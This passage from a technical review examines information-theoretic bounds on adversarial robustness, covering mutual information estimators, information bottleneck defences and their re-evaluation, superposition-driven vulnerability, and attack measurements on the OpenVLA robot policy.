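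Polyanskiy and Wu showed that the formula is a lower limit for a Gaussian signal with independent, non-Gaussian noise. *Gaussian Assumption* (2012) extends this result to vectors with a given covariance matrix, and *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (2012) extends it to arbitrary networks. In *The Worst Additive Noise Under a Covariance Constraint*, Diggavi and Cover found that Gaussian noise is also the worst when the constraint is on the noise's correlations over time. The study notes *Tensorization* weaken the condition from independence to zero correlation. For a Gaussian signal, the formula is therefore a lower limit on retained information for every uncorrelated perturbation of the same variance, including one computed from the image, so it doesn't establish a ceiling.

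With correlated perturbations, the true information can be above or below the formula's value. In this table, the signal is Gaussian with variance 1 and every perturbation has variance 0.01, so the formula always gives 2.308 nats.

| Perturbation | True retained information |
|---|---|
| independent Gaussian noise | 2.308 nats |
| independent noise, uniform over an interval | about 2.48 nats |
| independent, always +0.1 or −0.1 | infinite |
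| δ = 0.1X | infinite |
| δ = −0.01X plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.0099 | 2.303 nats |

If δ = 0.1X, the attacked signal is 1.1X, and dividing by 1.1 recovers X exactly. The formula doesn't reflect this because it treats the variance of δ as uncertainty, even though X determines δ. The same is true of any attack that computes δ from the image by a fixed rule, in which case h(δ|X) has no lower limit. In the last row, the attacker uses a small part of the budget to cancel some of the signal, which lowers the true value slightly below the formula's value. Cancellation matters more with a larger budget. If the perturbation may have the same variance as the signal, δ = −X erases the signal completely, but the formula still gives 0.347 nats.

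The failure also occurs with ordinary pixels and a strict budget. In this example, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, all equally likely. The perturbation flips the binary digit worth 8, which changes every value by exactly 8, the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. The formula gives 2.23 nats per colour value. The true figure is ln 256 = 5.55 nats, because flipping the same digit again restores the original image.

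Tai argues that the formula still covers adaptive attackers because it bounds the capacity of the whole set of permitted perturbations, not the information left by a particular attack. But the digit-flipping attack belongs to that set and exceeds the bound by a factor of 2.5. Appealing to capacity doesn't help, because a channel's capacity is defined only once its noise distribution is fixed, and a perturbation budget lets the attacker choose that distribution. The Gaussian simulations couldn't have exposed the problem because they used only the kind of perturbation for which the formula is exact.

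The jamming model in *Correlated Jamming in a Joint Source Channel Communication System* (2014) suits an adaptive attacker better. The jammer sees the whole encoded message before it enters the channel and chooses the interference based on it, subject to a limit on average cost. A gradient attack has the same structure, so any ceiling for it has to allow for interference that depends on the signal.

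### Estimating information from samples

Outside such simulations, no formula is available, so researchers have to estimate mutual information from a sample of paired values (x, y). Tai used four estimators.

MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network T to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, like the estimator that Zhu and colleagues used. It relies on the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ E[T(X,Y)] − ln E[e^T(X,Y′)],

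where Y′ comes from a different pair. Training raises the right side towards the true value. The inequality holds for exact averages. With averages over a finite sample, the estimate can be too high, too low or even negative, which true mutual information never is.

InfoNCE also trains a network on real and mismatched pairs, but the network is given x with a batch of K candidates and assigns each candidate a probability of being x's true partner. The estimate is ln K plus the average of ln(probability of the true partner). That average can't be positive, so the estimate can't exceed ln K. With a batch of 128 the cap is 4.85 nats, however strongly x and y depend on each other, and an estimate of 20 nats would need a batch of about 485 million.

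KSG, a nearest-neighbour method named after its inventors' initials, needs no training. For each sample pair (x, y), it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in x alone and in y alone. If x and y are strongly dependent, samples close in x are also close in y, and the counts are small. In high dimensions, points tend to be about equally far apart, so the counts lose their meaning. Tai puts the practical limit at about 20 dimensions.

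The fourth method sorts the values into bins and computes the information from the histogram.

Tai measured the errors of the first three against exact values. The figures for MINE and InfoNCE are relative errors.

| Test | Estimator | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 7 dimensions, best settings in a search of 540 runs | MINE | 6.9% (mean) |
| Gaussian, 7 dimensions, 500 samples | MINE | 49% (median) |
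| Gaussian, 7 dimensions, 20,000 samples | MINE | 16% (median) |
| Laplace distribution | MINE | 21% (median) |
| uniform distribution | MINE | 32% (median) |
| mixture of Gaussians | MINE | 52% (median) |
| Gaussian, 256 dimensions | MINE | 93% |
| Gaussian, 256 dimensions | InfoNCE | 92% |

KSG gave no result above 64 dimensions. The 6.9% in the first row is the best case. In the test of sample size, the mean error at seven dimensions was 60% with 500 samples and still 57% with 20,000, because some training runs failed badly. The estimates also sometimes violated the data processing inequality. On chains X → Y → Z, the estimate of I(X;Z) exceeded the estimate of I(X;Y) by more than 0.05 nats in 9 of 135 runs, all at 32 dimensions. The averages over five seeds stayed within that tolerance.

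Tai reports that the theorem held in every case, even at 256 dimensions. Tai's explanation is that the estimators underestimate capability and robustness, which makes the slack look larger and can't produce a false violation. This is correct, but it also means that the test could hardly have failed. Even an estimator that always returned zero would pass. Tai calls this bias favourable for safety reporting, because a small measured slack would mean the true slack is small too, but it is unfavourable for testing the inequality because it hides violations.

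### What a sample can certify

More careful training can't remove the problem entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that if a lower bound on mutual information holds with high confidence for any data distribution, its value computed from N samples can't exceed the order of ln N. Their proof uses the fact that the information a variable shares with another can't exceed its own entropy.

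Suppose that 200 sampled images are all different. They might come from an unlimited supply, or from a collection of only 7,000 equally likely images, because 200 draws from 7,000 are all different about 6% of the time. A method that may be wrong at most 5% of the time can't rule out the smaller collection, whose entropy is 8.9 nats, so it can't certify an entropy above 8.9 nats from this sample, even if the true entropy is in the thousands.

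*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states more simply that, with high probability, a valid lower bound from n samples is at most ln n. That is 5.3 nats for 200 samples and 8.5 nats for 5,000, the two sample sizes Tai used most on OpenVLA. The number of samples therefore has to grow exponentially with the information to be certified.

The theorem on capability and robustness also requires an upper limit on retained information. Because MINE and InfoNCE approach the true value from below, they cannot provide one, so Tai uses the Gaussian formula instead.

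The limit applies only to methods that make no assumptions about the data, and researchers have recently looked for assumptions that are useful and plausible. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimators can be reliable if a few hidden variables account for the dependence between x and y. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. The method also reports confidence intervals and flags unreliable estimates, which would be valuable for robot policies. An action with seven coordinates might meet the condition, but the relation between a clean image and an attacked one probably doesn't, because the attacked image keeps nearly every detail of the clean one.

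*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) compares nearest-neighbour methods, MINE and InfoNCE with newer estimators built on normalizing flows (invertible networks that model a distribution) and on diffusion models. It argues that methods requiring more computation aren't always better, and identifies settings that are especially hard for each class of estimator. An estimator that does well on Gaussian vectors may therefore do badly on robot actions, as Tai's 52% error on a mixture of Gaussians suggests.

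### Histogram bias and sums over coordinates

Tai relies mainly on histograms for the robustness of real policies. The method takes 200 samples, divides each of the seven action coordinates into 16 bins, and sums over the coordinates. This estimator tends to give values that are too high.

Suppose that an attack makes the action completely random, so the clean and attacked values of a coordinate are independent, and that both are spread evenly over the 16 bins. The true information is zero. The joint histogram has 16 × 16 = 256 cells for 200 samples, so about 82% of the cells hold one sample or none, and the uneven counts look like dependence. The usual approximation for the bias is

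(16 − 1)² / (2 × 200) = 0.56 nats per coordinate,

or 3.9 nats over seven coordinates. With so few samples per cell the approximation is itself too low, and an exact calculation gives 0.63 and 4.4 nats.

Tai applies the Miller-Madow correction, which raises each estimated entropy by (m − 1)/(2N), where m is the number of occupied bins or cells and N is the number of samples. In this example, only 139 of the 256 joint cells are occupied on average, so the correction removes 0.27 nats per coordinate. That leaves 0.36 nats per coordinate, or 2.6 nats in total, for an action that retains no information. If the action uses four bins instead of 16, the bias is only about 0.02 nats per coordinate before any correction. A histogram therefore overstates robustness more when the policy's actions are more widely spread.

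Tai also replaces any negative result for a coordinate with zero. When the true value is near zero, this discards underestimates but keeps overestimates, which pushes the sum up further. Tai still calls the histogram estimate of capability, which uses 256 bins and 5,000 samples, "bias-free".

Summing over coordinates avoids the need for a joint histogram, which would be too large to fill. For two seven-coordinate actions with 16 bins per coordinate, it would have 16¹⁴, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, cells. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they record many neurons at once. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) handles it by assuming that neurons respond independently of one another once the stimulus is fixed. For a robot, the corresponding assumption would be that the coordinates of the attacked action are independent once the clean action is fixed. This is doubtful when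 a single change to the image shifts the whole movement.

Tai argues that the histogram score is a lower limit on the true robustness because, by the data processing inequality, sorting actions into bins can only lose information. Sampling bias aside, this is right for the binning, but the inequality doesn't cover the sum over coordinates. That sum is guaranteed not to exceed the joint information if the coordinates of the clean action are independent. In a reaching movement they usually aren't, because the hand moves forward, turns and opens as parts of one motion, so the sum counts the information they share several times.

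The constructed policy that reached 93.4% of the joint limit shows how large the effect can be. It computes seven action coordinates from two inputs. If each input has a variance of 1, then at ε = 0.05 the inputs retain 2 × 3.0 = 6.0 nats, and the clean and attacked actions can't share more information than that. But each coordinate alone can share almost 3.0 nats before rounding, so a sum over all seven could approach 21 nats. Tai doesn't state how the search combined the coordinates. It can't have used a direct joint count, because a joint histogram with 32 bins per coordinate would have had about 10²¹ cells for 100,000 samples. If Tai summed over the coordinates, the 93.4% may overstate how close the policy came to the limit, although summing the expert's entropy in the same way would inflate the limit as well.

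## Networks trained to carry less information

Training can reduce the information a network carries even if nobody can measure it accurately, because training only needs to minimize an upper bound on that information. In experiments that attack both compressed and ordinary networks, compression alone has given little reliable protection, and much of the early evidence in its favour came from attacks that were too weak.

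### The information bottleneck loss

For an image X, a label Y and an internal representation Z, the information bottleneck minimises

−I(Z;Y) + β·I(Z;X).

The weight β is the price of each nat that Z keeps about the image. Nobody can compute either term exactly for a real network, so in 2017 Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds. The result is the variational information bottleneck (VIB), whose loss Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, give as

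average of [−ln q(y|z) + β·ln(p(z|x)/q(z))].

The encoder turns each image x into a Gaussian distribution p(z|x), and the network draws z from it. The first term of the training loss is the ordinary classification loss. The second term, averaged over z, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p(z|x) and a fixed reference q(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Averaged over images, this divergence is at least I(X;Z), so training lowers an upper bound on the information z carries about x.

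Fischer and Alemi's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), from 2020, gives each class its own reference, q(z|y). Its penalty limits only what Z keeps about the image beyond the label. All the Gaussians have variance 1, so the penalty for an image is half the squared distance between the encoder's mean for that image and the centre of its class. The weight on the penalty is e^(−ρ), which means that a smaller ρ compresses more. (This ρ has nothing to do with the divergence limit for noisy classifiers.)

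The VIB penalty and control capacity both measure divergence from a central distribution, but control capacity takes the largest divergence over all perturbed versions of one image, while the penalty averages over training images. A useful classifier also can't make the VIB penalty low enough for a guarantee. Z must carry ln 2 = 0.693 nats to separate two equally likely classes without error, and 2.303 nats to separate ten. At 0.693 nats, even the sharper capacity limit gives no guarantee.

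The CEB penalty avoids this obstacle because it can be close to zero in a perfect classifier. If it stayed below 0.02 nats for every image the attacker could produce, no attack could move the distribution of Z by more than 0.2. But training applies the penalty only to the training images, so nothing in the loss limits how far from its class centre the encoder can place an attacked image.

### Early gains and the re-evaluation of 2021

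Alemi and colleagues reported that VIB training made classifiers of handwritten digits harder to attack. Fischer and Alemi later reported that CEB networks could withstand PGD better than networks trained on attacked images, with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues, who include Alemi, point out that these studies hadn't checked for gradient obfuscation, in which an attack fails because the network's gradients are misleading, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

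They first repeated the digit experiments. The VIB encoder produced 256 means and 256 standard deviations, and the network averaged its predictions over 12 random draws of z. The baseline was an ordinary network of the same shape. All the networks classified between 98.2% and 98.9% of clean digits correctly. Under the fast gradient sign attack, which changes pixels by the full budget in a single step, the VIB networks did much better than the baseline.

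The VIB networks scored above 10% accuracy against an attack with a budget of 0.5. No classifier should do that, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The attack therefore wasn't finding the most harmful images.

The researchers then ran PGD with a budget of 0.2 and 40 steps of 0.01, starting from several random points within the budget. With enough starts, the VIB networks' accuracy fell to zero. The 40 steps add up to 0.4, enough to cross the whole permitted range, so the starting point would matter much less if the gradients pointed in a useful direction. At a budget of 0.1, repeated starts could make the VIB networks less accurate than the baseline.

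On CIFAR-10, some unprotected networks scored above the 45.8% accuracy that an earlier study had reported for a network trained on attacked images, under a standard PGD attack with 20 steps and one start. An attack that makes unprotected networks look this robust can't support a claim about compression. Running the attack from more starts again reduced the accuracy of the CEB networks substantially.

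The final test combined three stronger attacks, each with 5 or 10 starts and 100 or 200 steps per start. Two of the three compared class scores directly instead of using the usual classification loss. The unprotected networks' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random training seed, and the best one kept 15.8%.

In plots of the loss around test images, the best CEB network's loss was nearly flat over large areas, which suggests why the weaker attacks failed. Suppose a network that classifies one-pixel images is confident in the right label for pixel values below 0.55 and in a wrong label above that. At a clean value of 0.5, the gradient is practically zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, but raising the value by 0.06 produces the wrong label. The control capacity for a budget of 0.06 is ln 2 whether or not an attacker finds that change.

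The 15.8% is hard to interpret. It is the best result from many training runs, and the researchers had already excluded the runs that collapsed to random guessing. It may reflect real robustness, or the three attacks may have missed some adversarial perturbations. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks give any gain over an undefended network.

Later work on other noisy networks gives further reason for caution. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds noise inside the network and shows none of the five usual symptoms of misleading gradients. In networks trained on attacked images, at a budget of 4/255, one version of the defence raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy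 dropped to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

### Compression favours predictive features, robust or not

Even a perfectly trained bottleneck may keep the features that attackers use. Training selects features by how well they predict the label on natural data, and the loss doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to perturb the input to change them.

Korshunova and colleagues tested VIB on a problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. Shifting each feature by up to 0.6 can reverse the means of all the weak features, but can't change the sign of the strong one.

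Korshunova and colleagues suggest that compression should make a network focus on the strong feature. But the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. The table gives calculated values for two representations that each keep a single binary value.

| Representation | Information about the input | Information about the label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
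| strong feature | 0.693 nats | 0.495 nats | 95% | 95% |
| sign of the sum of weak features | 0.693 nats | 0.683 nats | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both carry 0.693 nats, so the fragile one scores better on the bottleneck objective at every value of β. The trained VIB network was more robust than a linear classifier on this problem when it sampled its noise, but not when it used the mean of z.

Korshunova and colleagues designed a problem in which the compact solution is also the robust one, but their trained network didn't learn it. The sign of one feature always gives the label, and its values are spread evenly between -10 and 10. A second feature stays between -1 and 1 and has the right sign 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature. The trained network also used the second, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting that feature by 1 unit. The researchers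 aren't sure why the network used it, but they list the approximate loss and the training procedure among the possible causes.

### Features that share directions

Narrowing a layer can also create weaknesses. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up parts of others. This interference usually does little harm because few features are active in any one natural image, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images never contain.

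For example, a network receives three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and must report which is the largest. Its internal layer has only two dimensions. In an arrangement that Stevinson and colleagues use as an illustration, the three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The layer adds up the directions in proportion to the inputs, and each class score measures how far the result points in that class's direction:

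- score 1 = x₁ + 0.71·x₃
- score 2 = x₂ − 0.71·x₃
- score 3 = 0.71·x₁ − 0.71·x₂ + x₃

For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0), the scores are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, and the network correctly selects x₂ as the largest. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.1, the scores become 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03. The network now selects x₁, although x₂ is still the largest and the attacker changed neither. In a layer with three dimensions and directions at right angles, each score would depend only on its own input, and this attack would fail.

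For linear networks of this kind, the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that most favours class k over class j is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W maps the inputs to the layer and w_j and w_k are the class directions. Each input changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and the difference between the two class directions. In the trained toy networks, PGD found almost the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the formula was between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

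Accuracy under attack fell as the researchers packed more classes into each dimension:

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Some of the decline may come from the task itself, since picking the largest of eight numbers is harder than picking the larger of two. The number of dimensions also doesn't fully determine how vulnerable a network is. If the third direction in the example were (0.71, 0.71), increasing x₃ would raise scores 1 and 2 equally and could never change which is larger.

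The arrangement of feature directions may also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often works on another. When the toy inputs were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They narrowed the layer before the class scores from ten dimensions to two. As the layer shrank, the attacks followed the predicted geometry more closely. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects on the classes not directly involved rose from 0.16 to 0.89. The accuracies below are for clean images, images with blur, noise or simulated weather, and images attacked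 with PGD at 2/255.

| Dimensions | Clean | Corrupted | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under PGD was low throughout, so a narrow layer did not protect the network. Stevinson and colleagues infer that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a consequence of reduced capacity.

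It is weaker evidence that the narrow layer causes the vulnerability. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions don't have to overlap, yet accuracy under PGD was already only 13.8%. Most of the weakness must come from elsewhere, perhaps from interference in earlier layers. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy even rose slightly as the layer narrowed, from 15% to 20%. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and accept that other causes may dominate in practice.

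A layer with fewer dimensions doesn't necessarily carry much less information. Two 32-bit numbers can hold up to 44 nats, while identifying one of ten classes takes only 2.3 nats. The vision transformers had a narrower layer, but unlike VIB networks, they were trained without a penalty on each nat it carried.

### Networks that ignore too much

A network that discards too much information may not respond when an image's content changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with a classifier built from reversible steps, so its final layer keeps all the information in the image. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier uses 1,000 of the final layer's values as class scores and ignores the rest.

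The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the values the network ignored when classifying another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the widely used VGG19. A gradient search found similar images for ResNet-152, a standard network that can't be run backwards, but their scores matched only approximately.

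These changes aren't limited by a pixel budget, so they are a different threat from small perturbations. They also show a limit of every bound on how far an attacker can move the output. The output doesn't move here, so the total variation distance is zero and every upper bound holds, but the prediction is wrong for the new image. For example, a robot that ignores whether a cup is full will look stable when someone fills the cup, because its output stays the same, but it may then tip the cup over.

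Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual classification loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. To test this, they added one pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors while the pixel was present. Removing it raised the error rate to 73.8%, although the digits were unchanged.

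An ideal information bottleneck could fail in the same way. With ten equally common classes, the pixel carries all 2.303 nats of label information, and so does the shape of the digit if it is always legible. Keeping either one requires 2.303 nats, so the objective does not favor the shape. It also does not reward redundant evidence, which could have kept the prediction correct after the pixel disappeared.

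Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to read the label from the ignored values, while the main network learns to make this impossible. All evidence about the label then has to go into the class scores. This lowered the reversible network's error rate without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where the background texture revealed the class during training but was random during testing, the error rate fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper reports larger gains of up to 38 percentage points, but those compare the new method in the reversible network with ordinary training in a ResNet.

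### Policies that pay for information

Researchers can also charge a policy for the information it takes from its observations. In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) maximise reward minus a price for each nat of mutual information between states and actions. Call the price τ, and let Q(s,a) be the estimated long-term value of action a in state s. For fixed values, the best policy is

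π(a|s) = π̄(a)·e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s),

where π̄ is the policy's average distribution over actions and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method alternates between computing π from π̄ and π̄ from π, much like the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. At a high price, the policy keeps to its usual actions unless the state gives it a strong reason to do something else.

The information limit is an average over states, so by itself it permits the rare triggers described earlier, as does the penalty in multi-agent training. The formula for the policy allows a stronger conclusion. Suppose that, for every observation the attacker can produce, the estimated values of the best and worst actions differ by at most R. The policy's divergence from π̄ is then at most (R/τ)²/8 at each of these observations. This is also an upper limit on control capacity, and the square-root bound becomes

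TV ≤ R/(2τ).

This guarantee limits how reliably the policy can choose the better action. For example, if a policy has two actions that are equally common on average and R/τ is 0.4, no attack can move the action distribution by more than 0.2. The true maximum is 0.197, so the bound is tight. But even when one action is better by the full R, the policy chooses it only 60% of the time. Choosing it 97.7% of the time requires an R/τ of 3.75, at which point the bound no longer rules out any change in the distribution. The calculation also assumes that a trained network follows the formula exactly.

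In the MuJoCo robot simulator, Leibfried and Grau-Moya's method earned rewards competitive with those of other leading methods, and it beat one of them on a four-legged walking task. A policy can therefore perform well under a moderate information penalty. But high rewards are not evidence of robustness to attack, and the calculation above suggests that the penalty alone does not guarantee robustness for a policy decisive enough to be useful.

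### Compression and attack power in image transmission

In wireless transmission, a limit on the attacker depends directly on the degree of compression. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of sending an image over a noisy radio link. The classical system compresses the image into bits and protects them with an error-correcting code. The learned system uses one neural network to turn the image into a signal and another to reconstruct it. The attacker adds interference to the received signal, and a system's robustness is the least interference power that raises the reconstruction error to a target D.

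Let M be the number of values in the image and N the number in the signal, so that M/N is the compression ratio. For the classical system, the least attack power is at most

s/(r^(M/N) − 1) − 1

times the power of the channel's own noise. Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio, and r is larger for images that are harder to compress to the target error. With s = 15.8 and r = 1.2, the limit is 13.8 at a compression ratio of 4 and 3.8 at a ratio of 8. At a ratio of 16 it is below zero, which means that the system misses the target even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavier compression makes classical systems much more fragile.

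The paper applies this upper limit only to the classical system, but it holds for the learned system too, because it follows from the capacity of a channel with added Gaussian noise, which no method of transmission can exceed. This undermines the paper's theorem on when the learned system is more robust. The theorem requires a lower limit on the learned system's attack power to be at least as high as the upper limit. Since both limits apply to the learned system, they would have to be equal for any target that the system can meet.

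The lower limit itself has a useful interpretation. If the learned decoder never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor G, the attack power must be at least about

(√D/G − √P)²,

where P is the total power of the channel noise and √D/G is larger than √P. Training on noisy signals favours a small G, because a decoder that magnified small changes would also magnify the noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lossy encoding can add to this resilience. In the formula, compression would raise the required attack power only if it came with a smoother decoder.

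Their experiments compare the systems only at a compression ratio of 4, and so don't measure the effect of compressing more or less. On CIFAR-10 images at a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 decibels (the 15.8 used above), the best attack on the learned system needed a power of 0.11, about 14 times the 0.0075 needed against the classical system. In a second task, which transmitted measurements of the radio channel instead of images, the factor was 16.

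Both factors compare the best attacks the researchers found, and the minimum attack power may be lower for either system. Against the classical system, an attack that exploited weak points in the error-correcting code needed a third of the power of an attack that a learning algorithm had found by trial and error. A similar improvement against the learned decoder would reduce its advantage from a factor of 14 to about 5.

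## Ceilings measured on the image encoders of a robot policy

Tai tested the theorem on OpenVLA-7B, whose DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders feed a language model that produces the action. The tests used four LIBERO task suites. Spatial varies the scene layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goals, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks. Each suite has its own fine-tuned version of the policy.

Tai ran these versions on camera frames from recorded demonstrations and attacked the frames with PGD at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. The attack took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, and lowered the probability of the action that the policy chose on the clean frame. Each combination of suite and budget had three runs of 200 frames, for 48 runs in total. The capability scores came from 5,000 frames per suite. All values in the table are in nats.

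| Quantity | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic ceiling | 186,500 | 152,500 | 118,600 | 85,100 |
| Pixel-level ceiling | 5,970 | 4,932 | 3,900 | 2,888 |
| Encoder-level ceiling, lowest to highest suite | 156.4–227.3 | 108.5–167.8 | 60.9–115.6 | 38.9–81.6 |
| Output-alphabet ceiling | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Measured capability plus robustness | 3.6–10.5 | 3.6–10.6 | 3.6–10.5 | 3.6–10.3 |

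The isotropic ceiling treats all 49,152 colour values as independent and equally variable. The pixel-level ceiling applies the Gaussian formula to the principal components of the frames, and the encoder-level ceiling applies it to those of the encoder's features. All three are meant as upper limits on the retained information. The joint limit also includes the entropy of the expert's actions, about 25 to 27 nats.

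### The action format gives a lower ceiling

OpenVLA's action format limits the information that the clean and attacked actions can share to 7 × ln 256 = 38.8 nats. The lowest encoder-level ceiling across the 16 combinations of suite and budget is 38.9 nats, for Object at 16/255, so none of them gives a lower limit than the format does. If the robot only distinguishes an open gripper from a closed one, as Tai describes, the format's limit drops to 6 × ln 256 + ln 2 = 34.0 nats.

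Tai argues that the encoder-level joint limit begins to constrain policies because capability already uses 5% to 9% of it at 8/255. That range comes from dividing the capability on Spatial, 7.54 nats, by the limits of all four suites. With each suite's own capability, the share runs from 1.9% on LIBERO-10 to 8.5% on Goal. A simpler joint limit adds the expert's entropy, which caps capability, to the 38.8 nats that cap robustness. This limit is 64 to 66 nats, depending on the suite, and is lower than the encoder-level joint limit in every suite at every budget.

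Other work also points to the action format as the bottleneck in some robot policies. *The Compression Gap* (Shiba, 2026) compares two policies that use the same image features. One is Diffusion Policy, which produces continuous movements by removing noise step by step. The other encodes the next 32 movements as eight tokens from a codebook of 1,000. These tokens carry at most 8 × ln 1,000 = 55.3 nats (about 80 bits), or 1.7 nats per movement, while OpenVLA can use up to 38.8 nats per movement.

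If the codebook has the lowest capacity of any stage, a better encoder should help the tokenised policy less than it helps Diffusion Policy. Shiba replaced ResNet-18, a small standard image network, with SigLIP and measured success rates on LIBERO-10. Diffusion Policy improved by 21.2 percentage points in its smaller version and 26.0 in its larger one, while the tokenised policy improved by 3.6 and 10.4.

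The follow-up tests support the explanation less well. A larger codebook should let more of the encoder's improvement through:

| Codebook size | Limit per 32 movements | Success with ResNet-18 | Success with SigLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.3 nats | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 points |
| 1,920 | 60.5 nats | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.2 points |
| 4,375 | 67.1 nats | 54.6% | 58.6% | 4.0 points |

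The gain of 15.2 points appears because the ResNet-18 version got worse, while the SigLIP version barely changed. Widening a bottleneck shouldn't make a policy worse, and at the largest codebook the gain is back to 4.0 points. Shiba treats the middle row as the key causal evidence, but each figure is the best result from a single training run. In another test, the newer encoder SigLIP 2 raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 57.6% to 62.8% but lowered the tokenised policy's from 57.4% to 44.2%. A bottleneck would explain why the tokenised policy failed to improve, but not why its success rate fell by 13 points.

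The limits are certain whichever link is narrowest in practice, because they depend only on the number of possible outputs. But they are far too high to stop an attacker from selecting a particular harmful movement. Even the smallest of these codebooks allows 10²⁴ sequences of eight tokens.

### Why no violation was possible

In all 48 runs, capability plus robustness stayed below the joint limit. Tai counts these as 48 confirmations of the theorem on a real policy.

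The histograms used to compute the scores could not have shown a violation of the joint limits. With 256 bins per coordinate, the capability score can't exceed 38.8 nats, and with 16 bins, the robustness score can't exceed 19.4 nats. The correction for sample size adds less than half a nat in total, so the sum stays below 59 nats for any data, including random numbers in place of the policy's actions. The lowest encoder-level joint limit was 64.2 nats, and the pixel-level joint limit was above 2,500 nats in every run.

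The theorem is proved, so a violation would have revealed a fault in the measurements or the code. Zero violations show only that the histograms did not exceed their own maximum. The ceilings could still be incorrect, because a ceiling that was wrong by a factor of 40 at the pixel level would also have passed.

The other tests of the theorem on OpenVLA have the same weakness. One used the Square Attack, which searches for harmful changes without gradients, on each suite at 8/255. Another summed scores over sequences of ten frames, and the totals were between 13 and 107 nats, against joint limits of 36,300 to 42,500 nats.

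### What the pixel-level ceiling counts

The pixel-level ceiling is lower than the isotropic one by a factor of about 30, and most of this drop comes from the small number of frames used to compute the principal components. Each suite supplied 1,500 frames, which can reveal at most 1,499 directions of variation, and the formula counts the other 47,653 directions as having no variation. The ratio of colour values to directions, 49,152 to 1,499, is 32.8, close to the size of the drop. Tai attributes the drop instead to the structure of natural images, whose variation is concentrated in a few strong directions.

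The table of ceilings confirms that nearly every direction the sample could reveal was well above the noise, even at the largest budget. Doubling the budget quadruples the noise variance, which lowers the ceiling by ln 2 = 0.693 nats for every direction whose signal is much stronger than the noise. For 1,499 strong directions, the loss would be 1,039 nats. The pixel-level ceiling fell by 1,038 nats from 2/255 to 4/255, by 1,032 at the next doubling and by 1,012 at the last. The sample had too few frames to reveal the directions too weak to matter.

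More frames would probably raise the ceiling considerably. The Gaussian formula is concave in the covariance matrix, so its value for a sample is, on average, below its value for the full set of images. The pixel-level figure can therefore be too low to be an upper limit even if the images are Gaussian and the perturbation is independent noise, and a gradient attack's perturbation is not independent noise.

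### Pooled features and the features the policy reads

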